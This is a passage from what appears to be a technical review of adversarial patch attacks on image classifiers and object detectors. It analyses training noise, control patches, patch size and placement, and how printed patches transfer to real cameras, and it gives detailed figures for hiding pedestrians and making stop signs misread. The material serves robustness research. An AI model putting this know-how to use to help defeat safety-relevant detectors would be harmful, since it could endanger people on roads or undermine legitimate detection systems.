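*Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) trained patches to stop four vision transformers from recognising people. These image classifiers are networks that split an image into small squares and process them as a sequence. The training noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, or 25.5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. This is far more than a decent camera normally produces in daylight, so it's better understood as a safety margin than as a model of a particular camera.

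The value probably comes from *DAP* (2023), which lists "Random Noise ±0.1" among its transformations and whose method Cools and colleagues adapted. The two settings may differ, though. If *DAP* draws its noise evenly from −0.1 to 0.1, that noise has a standard deviation of only 0.058 and a third of the variance of the noise Cools and colleagues used.

The order of the transformations can matter as much as the noise's standard deviation. Cools and colleagues also shrink or enlarge the patch, to as little as a quarter of its original 128-pixel width. If the program adds noise first and then averages each block of 16 pixels into one, a standard deviation of 0.1 falls to 0.025. If it adds noise after resizing, the standard deviation stays at 0.1, so the final noise can differ fourfold between papers that report the same number.

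The patches succeeded on between 40.04% and 99.97% of images, depending on the classifier. The noise level was the same throughout, so these results can't show whether the noise helped. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* doesn't state its value of $\sigma$, and its tests vary the epochs, the patch size and the loss function but not the noise. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) use no training noise in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. Their EOT consists of rotations of up to 20 degrees either way and brightness changes of up to 10%. They apply all their patches digitally, so their results don't show whether a printed patch would have worked less well without the noise.

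#### Indirect evidence

*AdvScene* comes closest to testing training noise. It compared three groups of transformations. The first changed the patch's position, size and perspective, the second combined blur, noise and JPEG compression, and the third imitated a camera's limited resolution and range of colour values. Most of the benefit came from the first group. Noise therefore seems to matter less than geometry, but its own effect is unknown because *AdvScene* grouped it with blur and compression. Noise could even be harmful, with blur and compression providing the group's slight benefit.

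*Assessing the Impact of Transformations on Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Sava, Schulze and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks at several distances and angles. Some transformations were essential whatever the target class. The value of others depended on the circumstances, and some helped at long range but not close up. The best noise level might also depend on distance, because a pattern seen from far away covers fewer pixels. Adding more kinds of disturbance doesn't always help. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found that simulating weather during training didn't improve its patches and may have weakened them.

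There is evidence that noise can break an attack trained without it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) changed images with a bounded perturbation in several ways and counted how many stopped fooling the classifier. Noise, blur and JPEG compression defeated more of the perturbations than changes in brightness or contrast did, though no change defeated them all. This is a good reason to expect adding noise during training to help, but the experiment is a decade old and used small perturbations, and a high-contrast patch may be less fragile.

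Noise can also make the model's task harder. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a paper on defending against patches, tested classifiers on images with unfamiliar patches, with and without noise. The noise lowered accuracy from 86% to 78% for one version of the defence and from 83% to 81% for another. If a patch test produces more errors under noise, the pattern may have survived the noise well, or the noise may have caused the errors by itself. Separating the two explanations requires a test on equally noisy images without the patch.

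### Noise as the means of attack

RLAB, the attack described in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, measures how much adding noise to each 2-by-2-pixel square would lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class. A program trained by reinforcement learning then decides how many of the most sensitive squares should receive noise, up to eight at a time, and how many of the least sensitive should lose it. This continues until the classifier makes a mistake or the attack has used 3,500 queries. A final clean-up reduces the distortion further.

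The platform's designers tested four noise levels on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 as the classifier. The standard deviations in the table are calculated from the variances.

| Noise variance | Standard deviation | Average queries | Average L2 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.022 | 981 | 4.42 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 621 | 5.31 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 178 | 2.48 | 100% |
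| 0.01 | 0.100 | 123 | 6.24 | 100% |

The effect on speed is clear. Each increase in variance lowered the number of queries, by 87% over the whole range.

The effect on similarity is much less clear. The paper's text states that higher noise levels increased the final L2, but the table shows L2 rising, falling by more than half and then rising again. A variance of 0.005, which the designers adopted, appears to be an exceptionally good choice.

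That exception looks suspicious. A square of 2 by 2 pixels has 12 colour values, so adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to $m$ squares gives

$$(\text{L2})^2\approx 12\,\sigma^2 m$$

Doubling the variance from 0.005 to 0.01 doubles each square's contribution to the squared L2. But the squared L2 in the table grows more than sixfold, which would require about three times as many squares, even though the attack used 31% fewer queries.

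The column may mix averages with maximums. In another table, the paper gives an average L2 of 2.48 and a maximum of 4.74 for its chosen noise setting, 0.005. For an attack that darkens squares instead of adding noise, the comparison of settings lists 6.94 as the average L2, but the other table lists 6.94 as the maximum and 3.93 as the average. If the other three values for noise are also maximums, replacing 2.48 with 4.74 would make the column 4.42, 5.31, 4.74 and 6.24. That would still include a small dip but fit the text much better. This is only a guess without the original data, so the 2.48 is weak evidence that a medium noise level preserves similarity best.

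All four settings reached 100% success, so the success rate can't be used to choose between them. RLAB keeps going until it succeeds, so differences in difficulty show up in the number of queries. A lower query limit would have made some of these differences visible in the success rate too. At the lowest noise level, the average was 981 queries and the maximum was 3,500, so at least 16% of the images must have needed more than 500. A limit of 500 would therefore have reduced success there to 84% or less.

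Square size had a larger effect than noise level. Enlarging the squares from 2 by 2 to 4 by 4 pixels raised the average L2 from 2.48 to 11.29, again with 100% success.

RLAB is a digital attack that must be able to change chosen pixels in the image file. Somebody with a printed sticker can't control which pixels of the camera's image the sticker will fill. RLAB's results help explain the trade-off between queries and distortion, but they don't show how much noise a printed patch should contain.

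### Random noise as a control

A patch of random pixels with the same size and position as the adversarial patch shows roughly how many errors come from merely covering part of the image.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* includes a random patch as a control. On photographs of people, the detector YOLOv2 had an average precision of 92.23 with the random patch and 24.97 with AdvPatch, an earlier design optimised against the same detector. Average precision without a patch is 100 by construction, so the random patch caused a drop of about 8 points and AdvPatch a drop of about 75. Covering part of the image therefore explains little of AdvPatch's success.

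The same two patches compare differently on detectors that the optimiser hadn't used. The table lists five of the study's eight detectors, and its last column shows the drop caused by the random patch divided by the drop caused by AdvPatch.

| Detector | AP with random patch | AP with AdvPatch | Random drop as a share of AdvPatch's drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used in training) | 92.23 | 24.97 | 10% |
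| YOLOv5m | 96.69 | 74.14 | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54 | 72.55 | 20% |
| DETR | 77.68 | 51.22 | 46% |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40 | 80.65 | 60% |

AdvPatch lowered YOLOv5x's score by 19 points, but the control, random pixels, lowered it by nearly 12. AdvPatch's pattern therefore accounts for fewer than 8 of the 19 points. Controls matter most when attacks are weak, as they often are on models they weren't trained on.

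A control also needs several runs. In *DRIFT*, random patches had an average ASR of 3.7% against one robot-control model and 6.5% against another. But in one group of tasks the ASR was 8.8% ± 7.0 points, so a single run could have given a very different result.

#### When random pixels are too weak a control

Some models react more strongly to other harmless content than to random pixels, which don't look like anything. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) compared optimised patches with three controls: uniform noise, plain black and a picture of a sign that the model had not learned to recognise. In the background, black and noise had no effect at any size. In the foreground, all three controls had more effect, and black had the most. The optimised patches always had the strongest effect, but using only noise as a control would have underestimated the effect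 of covering the foreground.

*Detect and Suppress* (2026), a paper on defending robot-control models, reports a more extreme case. A patch with an ordinary picture of a robot gripper reduced the robot's success rate to 30.4% in one setting and 4.4% in a harsher one. UADA, an optimised attack, reduced it only to 46.8% and 26.0%. The gripper picture probably confuses the model because it resembles part of the robot. If random noise had been the only control, the results would have suggested that a strong attack on this model requires optimisation.

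The control patch can also account for much of an attack's apparent effect. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* reports a detector mAP of 34.15% on clean images in a test with weather effects. For patches labelled "ON", presumably because they sat on the vehicles, a control patch lowered this to 16.48% and the two optimised patches lowered it to about 7%. The control alone produced nearly two-thirds of the optimised patches' drop. The paper attributes the damage mainly to the optimised patterns. This fits its "OFF-Side" patches better, where the control left an mAP of 28.86% and the optimised patches left 12% to 14%.

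Liang and colleagues check each image separately because a plain patch can hide many people by itself. They first test the model with a plain grey patch as a control and keep only the images in which the model still finds the person. The conditional attack success rate is the share of those images in which the adversarial patch hides the person. Suppose grey patches hide 40 people out of 100, and adversarial patches hide the same 40 and 30 more. The ordinary success rate is 70%, which includes the 40 people whom a grey patch also hides. Subtracting the control rate of 40% gives 30%, but that is a share of all 100 people, and only 60 were left to hide. The conditional rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

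## How do patch size and placement alter the trade-off?

Larger patches usually succeed more often, and moving a patch without changing its size can affect success just as much. Both effects can be larger than those of epochs, clipping or noise, so anyone testing those settings has to keep size and position the same, or vary them in the same way for every attack. A larger patch can, however, look either more or less like the clean image.

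### Size and position can mask other effects

Attack success rose by 12.6 percentage points when Dutta and Zhang raised IAP's update limit sevenfold, and by at least 18.5 points when they raised the patch's coverage from 2% to 4%. If a comparison of short and long training also used patches of different sizes, readers could easily mistake an effect of size for an effect of training. Lee and Kolter's tests with and without clipping have a similar problem, because the patch's size and position also changed.

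Patch size also limits how much other settings can improve the success rate. At 14% coverage, IAP succeeds on 99.4% of images, so changing other settings can raise the rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. Testing the effect of epochs or noise therefore requires a smaller patch that still fails fairly often.

The share of an image that a patch covers depends on the size of the image as well as the patch's side length. The 100-pixel patch that Pavlitskaya and colleagues used covers 5.78% of the image, while the 120-pixel patch in *PhysPatch* covers only 1%, because its images are much larger (1600 by 900 pixels). Coverage grows with the square of the side length, so enlarging a patch from 90 to 120 pixels increases its coverage by 78%. Doubling a physical patch's distance from the camera cuts its coverage to about a quarter. As Pavlitskaya and colleagues point out, a patch that fills much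 of the image has to be either very large or close to the camera.

### Success rises with size, then levels off

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried seven patch sizes, from 20 to 140 pixels wide. Patches under 60 pixels had an ASR below 50%, the 100-pixel patch exceeded 90%, and larger ones did little better. The team compared each patch with a white one of equal size, so the rise doesn't simply come from hiding more of the scene. But this test used only eight images and ideal conditions. In their test on 5,000 photographs, randomly placed 100-pixel patches reached 72.1%.

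In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to generate patches that make a classifier output a chosen class. They chose where to put each patch using Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of an image that contribute most to a classifier's score for a class. They tested five patch sizes on a ResNet classifier.

| Attack | Coverage and success |
|---|---|
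| Pavlitskaya and colleagues | Under 2.1%: below 50%; 5.8%: over 90% |
| Dutta and Zhang | 2%: 72.2%; from 4%: at least 90.7%; 14%: 99.4% |
| Kazoom and colleagues | 0.1%: 19.3%; 0.5%: 80.2%; 2%: 97.8%; 8%: 99.99%; 33%: 100% |
| *PhysPatch*, average of four models | 0.6%: 26.3%; 1.0%: 29.5%; 1.6%: 33.3% |

Success levels off for each of the first three attacks, but at different patch sizes, so no single coverage is large enough for all of them. Part of the difference comes from how success is defined. The figures here for Kazoom and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, while Dutta and Zhang require the label "toaster". When only the chosen class counts, Kazoom and colleagues' patch still succeeded on 93.8% of images at 2% coverage, but on 5.5% at the smallest size.

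Their lowest ASR, 19.3%, doesn't fit their own definition. They define ASR as the share of all images that receive a wrong label, and their ResNet-50 already mislabels about 25% of the clean images, so a patch that did nothing would score about 25%. They probably left out the images that the classifier got wrong without a patch.

*ColorFD* uses yet another measure of size. It puts four plain-coloured squares on each aircraft and measures each square relative to the box around the aircraft. Success rose as this ratio increased from 0.12 to 0.18, but much less above 0.15, the value the paper adopts. The paper doesn't specify whether the ratio compares side lengths or areas. At 0.15, the four squares would cover about 9% of the box if it compares side lengths, and 60% if it compares areas. The paper gives lower visibility as a reason for stopping at 0.15 but doesn't measure visibility.

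#### When a larger patch does worse

Enlarging a poorly placed patch doesn't always make the attack more successful. Kazoom and colleagues tested patches 32 and 64 pixels wide, placing them in the centre of the image, at random positions and at the position chosen with Grad-CAM.

| Classifier | Centre, 32 px | Centre, 64 px | Random, 32 px | Random, 64 px | Grad-CAM, 32 px | Grad-CAM, 64 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
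| DenseNet-121 | 91.5% | 79.7% | 29.5% | 14.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 50.5% | 5.0% | 8.7% | 97.8% | 99.98% |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.7% | 79.9% | 2.7% | 87.9% | 98.4% | 99.99% |
| Swin-B/16 | 67.8% | 81.9% | 6.7% | 19.6% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

On DenseNet-121, the larger patch did worse both in the centre and at random positions, and Kazoom and colleagues don't explain why. Some of the reported figures may be misprints, because two tables that appear to cover the same 64-pixel test on ViT-B/16 differ by one digit in each of these results. The main table gives 79.89% for the centre and 87.91% for random positions, while the other gives 99.89% and 97.91%. If the higher figures are right, the larger patch did slightly better in the centre on ViT-B/16, rather than much worse. The Grad-CAM results match in both tables, so they are safer evidence on the effect of patch size.

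### Can a larger patch look more like the original?

Increasing patch size seems to have opposite effects on visual similarity in two attacks. In *PhysPatch*, FID rose from 3.14 to 3.72 and then 5.07 as the patch grew from 90 to 120 and then 150 pixels wide, so the attacked images moved further from the clean ones. Dutta and Zhang, however, found that larger IAP patches resembled the original more closely. They reason that a larger patch can spread the change over more pixels, so each pixel needs to change less.

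The two papers also measure similarity differently. *PhysPatch* compares whole images, while Dutta and Zhang report scores for both the patch area and the whole image. The patch-area score could improve while the whole-image score gets worse. Combining results from three of Dutta and Zhang's experiments, all on Swin Transformer Base, helps test whether this explains the conflict.

| IAP patch | Success | Local SSIM | Global SSIM |
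|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 6% coverage | 94.2% | 0.854 | 0.991 |
| Circle, 11% coverage | 99.2% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Square, 14% coverage | 99.4% | 0.97 | 0.994 |

Global similarity also rose slightly from the smaller square to the larger, even though the larger covers more than twice the area. The local shortfall from a perfect score fell by a factor of nearly five, from 0.146 to 0.030, which more than offset the extra area. Measuring similarity only within the patch therefore can't be the main reason for IAP's result.

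Failed attacks don't explain the smaller patch's lower local SSIM either. They could lower the average, because IAP keeps changing an image it fails on until the updates run out, and it failed more often with the smaller patch. But even if every failure at 6% had a local SSIM of zero and every success matched the larger patch's 0.97, the average would be 0.91, well above the actual 0.854.

#### The stopping rule makes the difference

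IAP has no budget and stops when the classifier is 90% confident in the target class. Suppose the attack needs a total improvement $\Gamma$ in its objective to get there, and that each of the patch's $n$ colour values has a gradient of size $g$. If all of them change by the same amount $a$, then for small changes

$$a=\frac{\Gamma}{ng},\qquad \text{mean squared change over the image}=\frac{na^2}{N}=\frac{\Gamma^2}{g^2nN}$$

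where $N$ is the number of colour values in the whole image. Doubling the patch's area halves the change to each pixel. It also halves the mean squared change over the whole image, because squaring rewards many small changes over a few large ones. In practice the benefit is probably smaller, since a larger patch has to include pixels that matter less to the classifier.

*PhysPatch* has no such stopping rule and always runs for 300 updates. Its loss function doesn't reward smaller changes. If the patch uses its full budget $\varepsilon$, then $a=\varepsilon$ at every size, and the mean squared change is $n\varepsilon^2/N$. Doubling the patch's area then leaves the change to each patch pixel the same but doubles the total over the image.

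Dutta and Zhang's explanation therefore holds, but only for an attack that stops once it has done enough. The results of the two attacks are compatible. A direct test would give *PhysPatch* a larger patch and a smaller budget together, and check whether it reached the same success with a lower FID. The paper varies size and budget only separately.

An unrestricted patch, like Brown and colleagues' toaster, already has local similarity close to zero, so enlarging the patch only lowers global similarity. Most printed universal patches are closer to this case than to IAP.

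### One patch in thousands of positions

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, separated the effect of position from that of the pattern. Their benchmark, PatchMap, uses ten published universal patches without changing their design. It pastes each patch onto ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, moving it two pixels at a time over a grid of 112 by 112 positions. The patches are 50, 25 or 10 pixels wide. For each position, PatchMap records a ResNet-50 classifier's predicted class and confidence.

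The table gives results for two of the patches on ResNet-50. An attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong class to an image that it classifies correctly without the patch.

| Placement | "Plate", 50 px | "Guitar", 50 px | "Plate", 25 px | "Guitar", 25 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (best of four preset positions) | 32% | 27% | 15% | 16% |
| Random | 39% | 32% | 19% | 19% |
| Over the object | 46% | 36% | 21% | 22% |
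| Best position for each image | 84% | 94% | 79% | 82% |

The success rate of the 50-pixel "plate" patch ranges from 32% to 84% depending on where it is placed, with the same pattern, size and classifier. At 10 pixels wide, the patch covers about 0.2% of the image (the paper's figure of 2% is an error), yet it still fooled the classifier in at least one position on 69% of images.

The benchmark also reports $\mathrm{ASR}_q$, the share of images that a patch fools at more than a fraction $q$ of positions. This connects the last two kinds of result:

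$$\text{best position}=\mathrm{ASR}_0,\qquad \text{random position}=\int_0^1\mathrm{ASR}_q\,dq$$

Dividing the random rate by the best rate gives the average share of positions that work on images the patch can fool at all. For the "plate" patch, this is about 46% at 50 pixels and 24% at 25 pixels, if both rates come from the same images. Halving the side barely reduced the number of vulnerable images but roughly halved the share of positions that worked on them. Using a smaller patch therefore lowers the success rate a lot only if the attacker can't control where the patch appears in the image.

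#### What this means for comparisons

Comparing attacks at only one position can rank them wrongly. The 50-pixel "plate" patch beats "guitar" by 7 points at random positions but loses by 10 at the best position for each image. Using one position can also make a defence look almost useless. Kimhi and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images. This training lowered the "plate" patch's success by only 1 point, from 32% to 31%, when the patch was in a fixed position, but by 7 points, from 46% to 39%, when it was over the object.

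To find the object, Kimhi and colleagues used a segmentation model, which labels each pixel as part of an object or as background. They put the patch where it covered the most object pixels, without any access to the classifier under attack. On four standard classifiers, the 50-pixel "plate" patch gained 13 points over fixed placement and 6.5 over random placement. (The paper gives the second gain as 8, but its own table doesn't support that.)

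These results have no control patch, so some of the gain may come from hiding the object. A control matters even more for the best-position figures, because with thousands of positions to try, a harmless patch would probably also cause a few mistakes, especially on images that the classifier only just gets right. The scale of the benchmark is also unclear. A full sweep of 50,000 images would require about 19 billion predictions, but the paper reports about 110 million. It reports excluding positions where the patch would extend beyond the image, but these make up only about a fifth of the total.

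*ColorFD* does include a control. Its search can place four coloured squares anywhere on an aircraft, or only in regions where a test square had lowered the detector's confidence. Restricting the search to those regions raised success from 71.5% to 78.9% on YOLOv3u and from 70.8% to 79.6% on YOLOv5u, but lowered it from 95.1% to 88.2% on Faster R-CNN. Noise patches did slightly worse in those regions than elsewhere on all three detectors. On these detectors, a good position helped only with a suitable pattern.

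### Positions that hide a patch

The position that gives the most success isn't necessarily the one where people are least likely to notice the patch. Dutta and Zhang observe that the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier are often those where people notice changes too. On the other hand, an attack there may need less change. IAP looks for a compromise by giving every possible position a score:

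$$G=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{patch}}J_k\,(\sigma_k+\lambda)$$

$J_k$ is the Grad-CAM value at pixel $k$ for the correct class, $\sigma_k$ is the local texture and $\lambda$ is a very small number. IAP places the patch where the total is highest. For example, if a smooth part of the object has $J=0.8$ and $\sigma=0.05$, and the grass beside it has $J=0.3$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the products are 0.04 and 0.06. IAP therefore chooses the grass, even though it matters less to the classifier. The score is close to zero wherever either $J$ or $\sigma$ is, as in a plain sky or a rough texture that the classifier ignores.

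SSIM is less sensitive to changes in textured areas, so one attack can score higher than another only because its patch is on a more textured area. Scoring both patches in the same place would show whether placement explains the difference.

But a good position alone can't hide a patch. When IAP used the Adam optimiser, it chose positions in the same way but lost most of its local similarity. Texture helps hide limited changes to the existing pixels, but a patch that replaces those pixels completely also removes their texture.

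Many of the best patch positions in an image file also cannot be reached on a real street. *PhysPatch* uses GPT-4o to choose a region where someone could attach a patch, then adjusts the patch's shape within it. Replacing this shape with a square of about the same area lowered success by 1.2 to 2.9 points on four models. So two patches of equal area in the same region may still not be directly comparable if their shapes differ.

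## Do digital results hold once the pattern is printed or displayed?

Digital results often hold only in part. Printed patches can lose most of the effect they had as image files, and the attack that works best in a digital test may not work best in front of a camera. The loss depends on the pattern's colours and detail, the light and distance, and whether the attacker uses paper, a projector or a screen.

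### Between the image file and the camera

A digital test pastes the pattern $\delta$ straight into the image. In a physical test, the camera records something closer to

$$\delta_{\text{seen}}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(a\,B(P(\delta))+b+\eta\big)$$

$P$ turns each colour into one the printer can produce. $B$ averages neighbouring pixels that the camera is too far away to resolve. The contrast $a$ and the brightness $b$ depend on the light and the exposure, and $\eta$ is sensor noise. The model is simplified, since real cameras also sharpen and compress their images.

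Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured the combined effect of printing and photographing patches. They used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and three cameras. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed from the digital original. This percentage exaggerates the distortion because it counts a change of one step out of 255 as a difference, and 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The size of the largest change is a more informative measure. It averaged 221 steps for the printed patches and 75 for the unchanged scene, though slight misalignment at sharp edges may have caused some of the gap.

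A printer's limited range of colours doesn't always weaken an attack. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then allowed their optimiser to use only the colours the printer had produced. Compared with an evenly spaced set of digital colours, this raised success on three of six ordinary segmentation models and lowered it on two of four detectors. They also compared palettes that had the same number of colours and matching lightness and saturation, but different hues. Success, after subtracting the effect of a control of the same size, ranged from 0.035 to 0.136. The particular hues available therefore seem to matter more than their number.

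#### Why small changes disappear

Distance has a more predictable effect. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many pattern pixels fit across one camera pixel:

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

The pattern is $R$ pixels and $s$ metres wide, and each camera pixel covers a patch of ground $g$ metres wide. If a pattern 256 pixels wide is printed on a 2-metre decal and each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, then $\rho = Rg/s = 7.17$. Each camera pixel therefore blends about $\rho^2 \approx 51$ pattern pixels into one colour.

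If neighbouring pattern pixels go up or down at random by $\varepsilon$, most of the changes cancel in this average, leaving a typical change of about $a\varepsilon/\rho$. If the pattern consists of areas of uniform colour much larger than a camera pixel, the change is $a\varepsilon$. The table applies this to a decal in weak light that halves its contrast ($a=0.5$), leaving out colour errors.

| Pattern | Change in the file, in steps of 1/255 | Change that reaches the camera |
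|---|---|---|
| Fine random detail, budget of 16/255 | 16 | 1.1 |
| Large plain areas, budget of 16/255 | 16 | 8 |
| Fine random detail, black and white on mid-grey | 127.5 | 8.9 |
| Large plain areas, black and white on mid-grey | 127.5 | 64 |

Biton and colleagues' measurements for one of their cameras imply that two photographs of the same scene typically differ by 4 to 6 steps, assuming the frames had one of the two common HD resolutions. The change in the first row would be smaller than that.

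The changes that lower digital similarity scores least are also the ones that printing or display degrades most. A low budget or a strong similarity penalty keeps changes small, and fine speckle on a textured surface lowers SSIM only slightly. Settings chosen for high digital similarity should therefore reduce success more after printing than in the digital test. Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker when they tested IAP on real objects, which fits this expectation. Optimising the pattern under simulated blur and colour errors can avoid part of this loss, but the pattern then has to be coarser or stronger, which usually makes it easier to see.

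#### Light is harder to simulate than geometry

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested a patch made with Lee and Kolter's method on a tabletop scene and tried to reproduce each physical change digitally. Size and rotation had broadly similar effects in both versions, but lighting did not. With the camera's exposure fixed, a bright enough lamp made the printed patch useless, and the detector, YOLOv3, scored as well as it did without a patch. The digital patch kept working over the whole range of brightness.

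The printed patch fails because strong light pushes different colours past the maximum brightness the camera can record, which erases the contrast between them. A camera with automatic exposure would avoid some of this clipping.

Under one coloured-light setting, the detector's mAP was 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the digital one, so the digital test made the attack look much stronger than it was in print. The gap remained even though Schack and colleagues had trained a small neural network to match the digital colours to the photographs. They tested a single indoor scene, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

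### Inconspicuous and visible attacks on traffic signs

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) directly compared an "inconspicuous" and a "visible" version of the same attack, which aimed to make classifiers read a stop sign as another sign.

The attack has two phases. The first finds the parts of the sign where changes affect the classifier most, and keeps the pixels whose change exceeds a threshold. The second optimises the colours within that mask, under random rotations, shifts and changes of brightness and saturation. Both phases minimise

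$$L=\beta_1L_{\text{colour}}+\beta_2L_{\text{size}}+\beta_3L_{\text{target}}$$

$L_{\text{colour}}$ penalises differences between the three colour channels of the change, which pushes the pattern towards grey, like dirt or graffiti. $L_{\text{size}}$ penalises large changes, and $L_{\text{target}}$ is low when the classifier chooses the attacker's class.

| Setting | Inconspicuous | Visible |
|---|---|---|
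| **Finding the mask** | | |
| Epochs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mask threshold | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Colour weight $\beta_1$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Size weight $\beta_2$ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Target weight $\beta_3$ | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| **Optimising the colours** | | |
| Epochs | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Colour weight $\beta_1$ | 1.0 | 0 |
| Size weight $\beta_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Target weight $\beta_3$ | 4.0 | 1.0 |

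Pavlitska and colleagues printed the altered signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them to imitate an approaching car. They tested a small classifier, a large one, and one with a spatial transformer, a learned step that can crop, rotate or rescale the image before classification. They trained each on two datasets, LISA (American signs) and GTSRB (German signs). No model mistook the unaltered stop sign for the target class.

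| Classifier | Training images | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| Large network | LISA | 52.01% | 61.0% |
| Spatial-transformer network | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| Small network | GTSRB | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| Large network | GTSRB | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| Spatial-transformer network | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

The visible attack did better in four of the six comparisons and equally well in the other two. This is consistent with the camera model, but the difference ranged from 0 to 100 percentage points. An evaluator who tested only the small network on LISA would have concluded that making the attack subtler does not reduce its success.

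The spatial-transformer network trained on LISA is the clearest case of digital success failing to carry over. In the digital test, it read the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit with 88.64% confidence under the inconspicuous attack and 99.99% under the visible one. On paper, both attacks scored 0%. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the changes to these two signs as almost invisible, which means that even the "visible" settings had produced a faint pattern. They suggest that this may explain the poor physical results, but not the gap between digital and physical success. Printing errors and lighting could well account for that gap, since they can swamp a faint change of colour. Distance is a less likely cause, because the classifiers work with images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and a nearby camera can easily resolve such a coarse pattern. (The paper's text says that attacks on this type of network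 worked in three of four physical cases, but its table shows one of four.)

These results can't be attributed to any single setting, because the epochs, learning rate, mask threshold and loss weights all changed together. The visible attack trained for two and a half times as many epochs in the second phase, but with steps a hundred times smaller. Its lower mask threshold also includes more pixels in the mask, all else being equal, so the two attacks may have altered areas of different sizes. The label "inconspicuous" is also imprecise, because neither attack had a penalty on the size of the change in the second phase, and the colour penalty allows a strong change as long as it's grey. To find out what made the difference, researchers would have to change one setting at a time and print several signs for each combination.

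### Simple simulations overstate success

Printing hundreds of patches is expensive, so most papers simulate them. In their 2023 benchmark, *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues tested how far the usual simulations can be trusted. They took 14,651 traffic signs from real street photographs and worked out the perspective and lighting of each so that a program could draw a patch on it as the patch would appear in that scene. For comparison, they built a simple simulation of the usual kind, which pastes one artificial sign per class onto random backgrounds and rotates it by up to 15 degrees.

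An attack counted as successful if the detector found the sign without the patch but missed or misclassified it with the patch. The table gives results for the version of the benchmark with 11 sign classes.

| Patch, in inches | Detector | Simple simulation | Realistic rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| 10 × 10 | YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| 10 × 10 | DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
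| Two of 10 × 20 | Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| Two of 10 × 20 | YOLOF | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| Two of 10 × 20 | DINO | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple simulation overstated success most for the small patches. It also ranked the sign classes by ease of attack in a different order from realistic rendering, so no fixed reduction can correct the simulated figures.

Lighting again mattered more than geometry. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, success rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 points on Faster R-CNN. They also ran a rare test that varied only the training noise, which made no clear difference. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of the signs with small patches without noise, and 15.7%, 15.4% and 15.6% with uniform noise of strength 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. However, the program drew the patches without printing or sensor errors, so the test couldn't show much benefit from noise.

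REAP is also a simulation. To check its realism, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a real patch and compared the real patches with rendered ones. The typical error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28/255. This is accurate enough for bold patches, but the changes made by an attack with a budget of 16/255 would be smaller than the rendering error.

#### Later physical tests

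Newer tests with real prints have mostly given similar results. Biton and colleagues attacked two detectors with patches for five objects. The detectors' average confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.66 with the digital patches, but only to 0.90 with printed copies, so the printed patches had less than a quarter of the digital effect. Results were similar for DPatch, an older attack, and for Lee and Kolter's more robust version of it.

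The ranking of designs can also reverse once they are printed. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, strips laid around a vehicle worked best in the digital test, lowering the detector's confidence that an object was present by up to 85.51%. In real aerial images, a patch on the roof worked better. The paper attributes this to the roof patch staying consistently visible. The strips were 20 centimetres wide, compared with 84 by 119 centimetres for the roof patch, so they probably lost more detail at a distance.

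*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), by contrast, reports that its patches, which were trained on two detectors at once, kept their effect after printing and in real scenes. This is compatible with the other results, since some patches can transfer well even when the average rate of transfer is poor.

Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from their printed decals, but their test could only rule out success rates above 0.133. The simulation had predicted 0.121, so the test could not distinguish complete failure from complete transfer.

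### Controlled viewing tests

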